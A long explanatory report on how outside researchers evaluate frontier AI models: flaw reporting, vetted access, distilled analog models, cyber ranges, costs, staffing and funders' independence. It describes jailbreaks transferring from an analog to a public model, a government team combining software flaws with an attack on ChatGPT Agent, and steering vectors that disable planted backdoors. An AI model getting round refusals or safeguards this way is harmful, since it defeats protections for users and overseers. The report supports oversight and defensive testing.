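A 2025 proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems includes a standard form. The researcher names the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw, says which policy it violates and, for harmful outputs, how often they appear. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to every affected company and decide how long sensitive details should stay private. The proposal also asks developers to adopt a safe harbour for researchers and pay rewards for finding safety flaws as well as security ones.

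*FLARE-AI*, the follow-up led by researchers at MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and the company Hugging Face, studied how well existing channels work. The team compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, government agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They also had security researchers use early versions of a new form to report real flaws they had found.

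Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. One required four answers and another up to 20, and the questions differed so much that a reporter could rarely reuse answers. The authors found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Most of the experts were North American or European, so the study may miss problems elsewhere. The authors were building a tool to solve the problem they described, but anyone can check their comparison against the published forms.

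Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on a tool that turns one flaw report into a file that many organisations can process. The person reporting has to answer only six questions. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that at its launch in July 2026 the tool was still a demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations.

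Developers are also not obliged to act on the reports they receive. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many frontier developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the companies listen, but they dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will. A team without his contacts will probably get a weaker response.

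### When safeguards block the defenders

A filter against cyber misuse receives the request but usually little information about who sent it. A security engineer at a benefits agency may ask a model to write a program that exploits an old server, so that she can check whether a repair worked. A thief would ask for the same program in the same words. If the model refuses both, the thief can try a stolen account or an open-weight model, while the engineer will probably respect the rules and go without the program.

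Developers deal with this by exempting vetted users. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, which used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in software. In June 2026 the company extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They had to meet security requirements, and most of them supported critical infrastructure. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

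These programmes seem to help defenders. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* says Glasswing has reportedly uncovered more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also reproduces a chart from the research group Epoch AI that shows monthly public reports of serious flaws rising from April 2026 and reaching about 1,500 in June. The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws people would have found anyway.

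Anthropic's vetting suits a power company better than a university team, because the company has important systems to protect and a security department that can meet the requirements. The team has neither, and it wants to find faults in the model itself, whereas the programme is for finding faults in other software. Even if the team were admitted, Anthropic could remove it later.

A fairer programme could let an outside body select some of the users, much as Longpre and colleagues suggest for safe harbours. The developer would still need to limit what those users could do, because approving the wrong person is more dangerous when the model can attack networks.

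### Small copies for open study

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months, for anyone to study. The company would train the analog, which would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, on the same data and then use the large model's outputs to make it behave similarly, a process called distillation. Researchers could look for weaknesses in the analog and pass on any remedies.

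The paper puts the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. An analog of that size would meet the 0.5% minimum for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. One at the 5% maximum would be ten times larger and cost considerably more, but its cost would still be small compared with that of the original training run.

A harder question is whether findings on the small model hold for the large one. The paper's evidence comes mainly from steering vectors, which are changes to a model's internal numbers that make a behaviour more or less likely. Researchers worked out a vector on a small model, translated it and applied it to a larger one. The table compares the model sizes in those tests with the difference in size that the proposal would have to handle.

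| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Size ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling a planted backdoor | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 | The trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5% |
| Disabling a planted backdoor in another model family | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 6 | The same |
| Seven steering vectors | 1 or 3 billion | 8 billion | 8 or about 3 | Matched vectors made on the larger model |
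| Reducing toxic text | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | About 2 | Toxicity fell by 20–25% |
| The proposal | 0.5–5% of the frontier model | Frontier model | 20 to 200 | No steering test |

The results are good, but they cover a much smaller gap in model size than the one proposed. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite evidence that models from 1 to 70 billion parameters represent words in similar ways. This makes transfer across a wider gap more plausible, but it doesn't show that behaviour transfers too. They admit that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models. All four work at Martian, an AI company, and one of them led the backdoor tests, so an independent test across a larger gap would be more valuable than another test across a small one.

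Translating a steering vector also poses a practical problem, because it requires comparing the internals of both models. The team would have the analog's internals, but only the developer has the frontier model's. The team could suggest a remedy but would have to trust the developer to check it.

Attacks are easier to transfer from the analog to the public product. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which jailbreaks made for one language model also worked on many others. If the team got past the analog's refusals, it could try the same prompts on the public product and see whether they worked. If every attack on the analog failed, that would be weak evidence about the larger model.

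An analog also couldn't answer the team's original question, because a model made deliberately weaker may fail to break into the benefits agency when the full model would succeed. To answer that question, the team would have to go back to using its customer account under its terms of service.

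## What skills and computing power does the work take?

Building a serious test of whether an AI model can attack a company network takes several kinds of specialist and months of work. The computing can cost from a couple of thousand dollars to several hundred thousand, depending mainly on how long the tasks are.

### The people behind one cyber test

To test whether a model could break into the benefits agency from the earlier example, AISI would probably build a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attack and defence) that resembles the agency's network.

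The design needs a penetration tester, someone organisations normally pay to break into their networks and report weak points. Simpler tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, ask the model to find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server, which makes them easy to mark. But Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that many of them use only Linux servers on a network where every machine can see every other, with few false leads and little realistic monitoring. The benefits agency would have Windows machines, firewalls and security staff. The tester therefore has to invent a coherent organisation, in which a document on one computer might reveal the layout of another part of the network. Ghanem, who was building ranges for AISI, said that this is hard to do with software that generates ranges automatically.

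An infrastructure engineer builds the network and keeps it running. AISI runs many virtual machines on powerful servers, which lets the engineer mix operating systems and put firewalls between them. Zero Energy's misconfigured router and the missing Windows protection both came from this part of the work. Help Net Security explains that the protection worked badly with virtual machines nested inside others. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs, according to Mathur.

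A machine-learning engineer writes the software through which the model acts. A long attack produces more text than a model can process at once, so in the tests for AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, staff gave the models a tool that condensed the earlier text. Without it, a model might lose access to a password it had found hours before, and the evaluator could mistake a fault in the software for a limit of the model.

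A statistician works out how many tasks and repeats a test needs and how much uncertainty remains in the results. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all twelve attempts, but a model with a 78% success rate would also succeed every time in about one in 20 sets of twelve attempts.

Finally, a policy analyst works out what the result means for a minister, such as whether the agency should replace its old server this month or next year. AISI also expects its cyber researchers to do some of the explaining, and an April 2026 advert for the role included writing for non-technical readers.

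### Why the combination is scarce

One person can fill two of these roles, but few people know both machine learning and practical network security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case where the combination mattered. A team at CAISI, the American testing centre, found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. Without expertise in both fields, the team might have missed the vulnerabilities or stopped at its first conclusion.

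The two skills usually come from different careers, and someone who has spent years becoming good at one has had little time to learn the other. AISI looks for published research when it hires people to attack models' safeguards. Its example of a suitable cyber engineer was a penetration tester with at least a year's experience who had designed challenges or ranges.

Ghanem adds that the people who could build realistic ranges are busy defending real networks, which he thinks is probably a good thing. AI companies compete for the same specialists. One technology executive quoted in TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* says AI safety researchers are among the people companies recruit most aggressively. He says jobs that once took two or three months to fill now take four to six months or more.

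### What the jobs pay

AISI published its salary bands in its *Misuse Red Team* job advert, which closed in September 2026. The institute adds a technical allowance to the ordinary civil service salary to compete with companies. At the top level, this allowance is £70,395, nearly half of total pay.

Pay at the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI and data science, gives some idea of pay in academic research, although the institute is not a university. Its *Offensive Security Engineer* (2026) describes a job building systems that turn ideas about AI-enabled attacks into repeatable evidence. The institute also advertised for a senior engineer (The Alan Turing Institute, 2026) and for a team leader on a two-year contract (The Alan Turing Institute).

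| Employer | Job | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Research engineer or scientist, junior to principal | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Offensive security engineer | £45,505–£51,465 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Senior offensive security engineer, fixed term | £54,612–£61,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Team leader, two years | £70,179–£85,000 |
| Technology companies, according to TechTarget | Senior AI specialist | $300,000–$650,000 (about £225,000–£490,000) |

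The comparison is rough because the company figures come from a recruiter, cover only senior staff and aren't specific to security jobs. Still, the bottom of the company range is about 55% above AISI's highest salary.

AISI's lowest salary is higher than the most a senior engineer could earn at the Turing Institute. If AISI raises its pay further, some of the people it attracts will come from other public research bodies. Those hires would strengthen AISI without adding to the number of people doing public-interest research.

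### Ways to find and train people

AISI can recruit from abroad more easily than most of the civil service can. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Security vetting is slower because the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A specialist from Toronto could therefore start on open research immediately but might wait years to work with intelligence material.

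These special terms have helped AISI grow from a little over 30 researchers in May 2024, by its own count, to more than 100 technical staff. Some recruits accept lower pay because they want to do the work. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes Xander Davies, a Harvard-educated computer scientist who leads a red team at the institute and chose it over a technology job in San Francisco.

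Growth doesn't show how long people stay. AISI's careers page quotes praise from two senior researchers whose job titles now include "former". Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* cites a Financial Times report that several AISI employees had gone on sick leave because of stress. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed a tight schedule for testing unreleased models and worry about how fast the technology was advancing. The report doesn't say what share of staff left. If the account is right, higher pay alone won't keep people.

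Training engineers on the job avoids some of the competition for people who already have both skills. In July 2026, AISI advertised for someone to protect its own research systems (*Frontier Research Engineer, Security*). It wanted good software engineers with an instinct for how systems break, and said they did not need to be career security specialists. It offered them mentoring and a training budget.

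A secondment, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, is quicker because the person already has the skill. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to make such exchanges of experts possible. A secondee from an AI company would bring useful knowledge, but might be reluctant to criticise the employer she expects to return to. Short stays are also a poor fit, because the work takes a long time. AISI needed more than three months to build Zero Energy, and in Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* it asked applicants to commit to at least 24 months and four days a week.

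Doctoral programmes produce deeper expertise, but slowly. A student who began a three-year doctorate when AISI opened in November 2023 would finish in late 2026. In that time, models went from failing most apprentice-level cyber tasks to breaking into a hardened network, so she would need a subject that stays relevant as models change, such as how to measure uncertainty in a test. A fellowship of several months could teach a working penetration tester enough machine learning to join an evaluation team, though it would take her away from defending a real network for a while.

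The number of places filled is a poor measure of any of these schemes, because fellows who use the training to get jobs at AI companies no longer add to the supply of outside evaluators, though some may still do useful safety work. A government that pays for fellowships needs to know how many fellows have taken such jobs and how many are still in public-interest work two or three years later.

Shared tools reduce the number of specialists each team needs. In June 2026 AISI published parts of the software behind its evaluations as its *Engineering Playbook*, adding to Inspect. Another tool, HiBayES, gives evaluators a ready-made way to model uncertainty. A university team can use these tools without hiring another engineer, though it still needs someone who can tell when the results are wrong.

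Teams can also buy a ready-made range. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens of scenarios and hosts them for the customer, but a developer could buy the same scenario and train its model on it. A custom range avoids this but costs more.

Officials need training too. In the summer of 2026 the University of Cincinnati hosted a four-day exercise in which the Ohio National Guard, state agencies and companies practised defending against simulated attacks. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) reports that more American states are using cyber ranges to train staff and find recruits. Experts interviewed for the article said ranges can also help people understand what AI can do. An official who has watched an attack spread through a network will probably ask better questions about a test report, but will still need to learn how to interpret its figures, including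 how much computing power the evaluators allowed.

### What Zero Energy cost

AISI's staff spent five months building Zero Energy. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so twelve runs at that price would cost about $2,000. The older GPT-6 Astra cost $429 a run, or about $5,100 for twelve.

Suppose one engineer on £110,000, in the middle of AISI's pay range, had worked on the network for all five months. Her salary would be about £46,000, or $61,000, roughly 30 times the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. The true difference is probably larger, because SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre also worked on the project. The $168 covers only tokens and excludes the servers that hosted the network, but including them is unlikely to change the conclusion that people and construction account for most of the cost. A university team building something similar would mainly need money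 for salaries, so free computing credits would help little.

AISI can reuse the network, so testing each further model costs only a few thousand dollars. But once a model succeeds twelve times out of twelve, the same test can't show whether its successor is any better. According to Mathur, AISI already plans a version with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. AISI therefore has to redo some of the building work each time models begin to succeed on every attempt.

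### When a small budget hides ability

On other tests the computing budget can decide the result. A model given more tokens can work longer on one attempt and correct its mistakes, or make several attempts. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its cyber tasks.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. There are about 4.6 doublings between those budgets, so each doubling adds a little over 5 percentage points. Going from 2 to 4 million takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt, while going from 50 to 100 million takes 50 million extra for about the same gain. Evaluators therefore pay more for each successive improvement and are tempted to stop early.

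AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that the tokens a model needs rise with the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, so an evaluation can miss what a model could do with more. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its earlier cyber range, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

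Headline figures depend heavily on how many tokens a model can use. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An official who saw only the results from the smaller budget would underestimate both what models can do now and how quickly they are improving.

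AISI still uses the smaller budget for some purposes, such as its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models on 70 cyber tasks, which allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A low limit reduces the cost of testing and leaves room for the models' scores to differ. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, removing the cap would push success rates too high for reliable estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. But newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a larger budget might have changed the measured gap between open and closed models. The low limit is reasonable for ranking models, but not for judging what a well-funded attacker could do.

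Even the larger budget, a limit of 50 million tokens per run, is affordable for many tests. AISI's runs with that limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model.

Tasks that take a human weeks are much more expensive. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens. At the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a run of that length would cost about $2,300. Twelve attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost about $550,000, nearly enough to pay four AISI engineers £110,000 each for a year. An evaluator who can't afford this may report that a model failed when it had only run out of tokens.

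More computing power seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes, but it doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for all software engineering tasks.

Evaluators can save money by finding the point where extra tokens stop being useful. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. This figure usually falls as the token budget grows, then rises once models are only prolonging failed attempts. Another AISI tool, optstop, continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise.

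These methods can't always find the limit of what a model can do. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on its ranges in April 2026, the model's performance was still improving with more tokens at the maximum budget of 100 million. Test reports should give the token budget and say whether performance was still rising when the test ended, so that a minister doesn't mistake the score for the model's limit.

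### Public computers

Governments also give researchers time on public supercomputers, but these can't run a closed model unless the developer shares the weights. The computing time mainly helps teams that study open-weight models, especially if they want to fine-tune a large one or examine its internals.

The US National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot offers American researchers and teachers time on computers from public agencies and companies. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the smaller Dawn machine in Cambridge. The EU's AI Factories, built around its shared supercomputers, also serve start-ups and small companies.

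For a security team, the rules of these programmes can matter more than the number of chips. Other people's work is on the same machine, so its operators have good reason to restrict a model that writes and runs attack code. The team needs their permission before it designs the study and has to consider how long approval takes. A two-month wait would do little harm to a long project on how fine-tuning removes safeguards, but would be a serious problem for a team testing a newly published model that criminals can download the same day.

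Using a facility built for security testing can avoid the dispute over permission. The US Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes one, Mjölnir, for evaluating AI models that help run and plan the electricity grid. Mjölnir would suit research on power stations, but a team studying the benefits agency would still have to build or buy its own network.

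## Who pays for the research, and does the money affect its independence?

Private donors pay for most of the AI safety and security research done outside companies and government institutes. The largest, Coefficient Giving, gives more than the other main donors combined. Some of the money comes from people who work for AI companies, or from foundations that own shares in them. An evaluator that accepts no payments from developers can therefore still depend on the industry doing well.

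### Pledges and yearly spending

Funders often announce a total for several years, so researchers receive much less than that in any one year. The Hewlett Foundation (2026), an American charity, aims to give $100 million through 2031 for work on new technologies and security. That is about $20 million a year, shared among AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

The table compares what funders have announced with the nearest figure for a single year. The yearly figures are still not fully comparable, because some funders count money when they promise it and others when they pay it.

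| Funder | Announced total | Nearest yearly figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | $351 million committed in 2025 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $204 million for reducing AI risks by June 2026 | Over $50 million in 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $125 million over five years for AI2050, a broad programme on AI's benefits | About $10 million for AI safety in 2025 |
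| Hewlett Foundation | $100 million through 2031 | $20 million in exploratory grants in 2026, half of it still only planned in July |
| Humanity AI, a group of ten US foundations | $500 million over five years | $8 million awarded from its shared fund by May 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion in the years ahead, including for medicine | Over $130 million in AI resilience grants in 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since October 2023 | Over $5 million in the round announced in December 2025 |

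Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its yearly totals, taken from its own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, include grants that last several years. For example, it recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and also runs its own funds. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million (Longview Philanthropy, *Frontier AI Fund*). The gap is larger at Humanity AI, where Almeida (2026) reported a $500 million pledge in February but Cummings (2026) put the shared fund at a little over $18 million in May. The member foundations also make grants separately, so the fund's total understates what they spend.

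Journalists can mistake a one-off fundraising success for regular income. METR said in August that it had raised $71 million in six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled this to an "annualized" $142 million, although nothing suggests that donors will repeat their gifts every six months.

### Public grants and company money

Britain has one of the largest public grant programmes for AI safety. Its biggest scheme, the Alignment Project, pools money from funders in several countries, but its first round has closed, according to the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA. In Canada, the research council and the signals-intelligence agency jointly fund projects worth several million dollars each. The agency has its own interest in software flaws, but the researchers can publish their work. Canada's AI safety institute has a separate research programme of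 about C$27 million.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation pays for most open university research on AI and cybersecurity, and its budget is under pressure. The European Commission promised new research money in July 2026 through its Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes, but had not decided whether independent researchers would get it. Italy has earmarked up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but as venture capital for companies.

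Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a small shared fund, the AI Safety Fund, with several charities. Its initial $10 million is about what Coefficient Giving commits every four days at its 2026 pace. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025. The companies' association then took over, as the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* explains. A shared fund makes researchers less dependent on any one company, but not on the industry as a whole.

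Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research as a recipient, and OpenAI later chose Apollo as an embedded evaluator. Companies also pay outside researchers through fellowships. Anthropic's fellowship includes mentoring and computing power, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Think tanks take company money too. Google supported RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how outsiders should get access to companies' models. RUSI discloses Google's support at the front of the study.

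The OpenAI Foundation could soon be a much larger funder than the AI Safety Fund. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its work on AI resilience. He argues in *Resilience in the age of AI* that society needs independent institutions to evaluate models. If the foundation pays for them, it will be funding checks on the company its wealth depends on.

### Is the ratio really 400 to one?

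The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA calculate that for every $400 invested in AI capabilities each year, about $1 goes to philanthropic research on AI safety and security. They estimate the philanthropic money at about $200 million, so their ratio implies $80 billion in capabilities investment, but in the same note they put that investment at hundreds of billions. At $400 billion, for example, the ratio would be 2,000 to one.

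The $200 million also looks too low. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work ($9–15 billion) as to AI safety in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest for grant seekers, gives figures for 2025 that add up to roughly $550 million, and its forecast for 2026 is about $1.8 billion. Many of its entries are guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another.

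If capability investment were still $400 billion, the bulletin's figures would give a ratio of about 730 to one for 2025 and 220 to one for 2026. The gap is very large in all these estimates, but 400 to one is not a reliable measure of it. The ratio also leaves out government institutes and the companies' own safety teams. It doesn't show how much money evaluators need either, since testing a model costs far less than building it. The white paper's more useful finding is that almost none of the philanthropic money reaches research on AI-enabled cyberattacks.

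### How funders shape the questions

Suppose the university team from the earlier example applies for funding to study how much a model would help an unskilled thief break into a benefits agency. Cybersecurity reviewers usually reason from past incidents, and may find the threat speculative because nobody has recorded such an attack. AI reviewers may see the agency's old server as a routine problem for its technicians. Either panel could reject the project for reasons that make sense in its own field.

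Researchers told the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA that some of them had changed their projects to suit open calls, because funders judged their work too applied for a research grant and too immature for a grant to put it into practice. These complaints were anonymous and came from people who want grants, but the white paper also cites a 2016 study in *Nature* which found that proposals succeed less often the more widely they range across fields. This penalty is weaker when funders don't organise reviewers by discipline, which suggests that the wider-ranging projects are not always worse.

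Dependence on a few American and British donors narrows the research further. Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the money in 2025, according to the bulletin's figures. It admits to blind spots and says it was slow to notice that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable. The smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also turns down some projects that Coefficient recommends.

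Some organisations try to protect their independence by taking less than half of their income from any one donor. For example, a European group that limits Coefficient to just under half of its budget could accept almost €1 million from Coefficient if other donors gave it €1 million, but nothing if it had no other donors. This rule protects groups that already have several donors, but makes it harder to start a group in a country with few donors.

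Other donors would fund research on different questions. Sears, who directs technology grants at the MacArthur Foundation, describes grants for work on civil liberties and the AI industry's influence on the US government. A programme on catastrophic risk could easily miss these subjects.

Research that relies on a large donor can lose its funding suddenly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a research fund that committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the fund collapsed too, and its grantees lost their support.

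The same thing could happen with AI wealth. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved an Anthropic stake worth $500 million into a non-profit vehicle. The OpenAI Foundation and many donors who work at AI companies also depend on the value of these firms, so a crash in AI shares could reduce several sources of money at once. Government grants would be less exposed. Coefficient Giving is also directing more money from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), though new donors help less if their wealth also comes from AI.

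### When the money arrives too late

An American philanthropy told the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA that it needs at least five months to get from a call for proposals to the first payment. It blamed board approval and its payment process, which is slowest for organisations outside the United States. Public funders mostly issue calls for proposals once a year and assess applications in several stages.

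In early 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if models could complete one-hour tasks when the team applied for funding, they could complete tasks of about two hours when the money arrived five months later.

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about 5.9-fold in a year. If the project takes a year after the five-month wait, models would be completing tasks of about 12 hours by the end. This may be an underestimate, because AISI has found that newer models exceed the trend. Its estimate of the doubling time had fallen from eight months to 4.7 within about three months, which is less time than most funders take to decide.

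The team's one-hour tasks would be far too easy by then. But the delay matters less for research that doesn't depend on the latest models, so funders don't need to make every grant quickly.

### Fast grants, lotteries and joint panels

Coefficient Giving has shortened its approval process, so a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The funder approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. On the 4.7-month doubling trend, task lengths would grow by only about 6% in that time, although the money may take longer to arrive.

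But Tsimerman has won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and an unknown team in Nairobi may not get that first conversation. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, according to the bulletin. A fast process with few reviewers also gives each reviewer more power. The bulletin says that Manifund can make a grant in days. Manifund publishes everything and lets several people make grants independently, which reduces dependence on one person's judgement, but it gave only about $6 million in 2025.

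A lottery would deal with a different problem, which is that reviewers may settle close cases by favouring famous applicants or familiar methods. Reviewers first remove weak or unsafe proposals, and the funder then draws winners from the rest, as the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has tried. The argument for it is that reviewers can recognise a bad proposal but often disagree about the good ones. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA cite research in which agreement between two reviewers of the same proposal was close to random on anything beyond a summary verdict.

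The draw saves some time on deliberation, but applicants still have to wait for the call and the first review. It also doesn't help the benefits-agency project if a single-discipline panel rejects it before the draw. In a joint panel, AI and cybersecurity reviewers agree on one assessment, so the project would at least be judged by people who understand both halves of it. Organising such a panel could take longer, and the shortage of people with both skills affects reviewers too.

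According to the white paper, nobody funding research on AI and cyberattacks seems to have tried any of the remedies it discusses. It argues that one funder acting alone would change little, but Coefficient Giving seems to be an exception, since it is large enough to change how most of the field gets its money.

A more useful change for fast-moving work may be to fund a team for several years and let it choose its questions as models change. The university team could then drop its one-hour tasks without applying again. Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research group. Joint panels would suit these longer grants, and small, fast grants could pay for urgent tests. Both kinds of grant need researchers to do the work, however, and METR has struggled to hire enough of them despite its recent donations, according to Business Standard's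 *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

### Payment by the companies under test

Outside evaluators still have no settled source of income, and their obvious customers are AI developers. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked who would pay evaluators and said that they needed "a viable business model".

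In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The conditions would bar frontier companies from owning or governing embedded evaluators, doing other significant business with them, or making any payment that depends on the findings. A fixed fee would meet the last condition, but an evaluator may still hope for more paid work from the company.

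METR and Transluce, two evaluators that OpenAI has chosen, have different rules on funding. METR says it accepts no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, according to *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, on the Argentine news site El Destape. The companies give it free model access and tokens, which it needs for its tests. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation.

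Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to accept money from developers and their staff. Like METR, it can also accept free computing credits. It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. In 2025, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6%. These donations came with no conditions on how Transluce spent them. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, and it promises to disclose any it does.

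METR's rule protects better against pressure from donors who work at the companies it tests, but Transluce's policy gives exact shares, so readers can see that its income depends far more on Anthropic's employees than on OpenAI's. Both organisations still depend on companies for access and free tokens.

Some critics also object to where the donors' money comes from. Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares support METR through his charities, but Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. That answers the charge of personal gain, but the foundation would still have more money to give if Anthropic did well.

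### People who move between the two

METR also has a written test for staff conflicts of interest, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Staff write down each possible conflict and how the person concerned contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test can catch conflicts that nobody thought to list, but METR's own staff have to imagine how the outsider would react.

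The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, relies more on specific questions. One is whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that an evaluator who left the company last month, or is discussing a job there, can still answer "no". He found such a case in METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's planned stock market listing, where one evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic. His evidence comes from the assessment itself, in which METR disclosed the talks even though the AEF-1 question didn't require it.

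Medical and scientific journals define competing interests more widely. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about those from the previous 48 months. Under a similar rule, an evaluation would have to mention that a team member had recently left OpenAI or consulted for it. Bak-Coleman gives an example of each.

He also found a gap in the rules on competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Goodfire might then have a reason to be too harsh on OpenAI, whereas the usual worry is that assessors will be too lenient.

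Friendships with company staff are harder to regulate than funding. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit, and concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

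Excluding people with company ties goes too far as a general rule, because people who have worked at AI companies know where to look for problems and few other people do. American heart-disease specialists have a useful compromise for writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant company tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how the company's systems work without deciding the report's conclusions.

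The evaluators also wrote the standard that applies to them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) identifies the Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, as Transluce's head of governance. Many professions began by writing their own rules, but outside experts on conflicts of interest could help close the gaps that Bak-Coleman found.

### What sponsorship does in medicine

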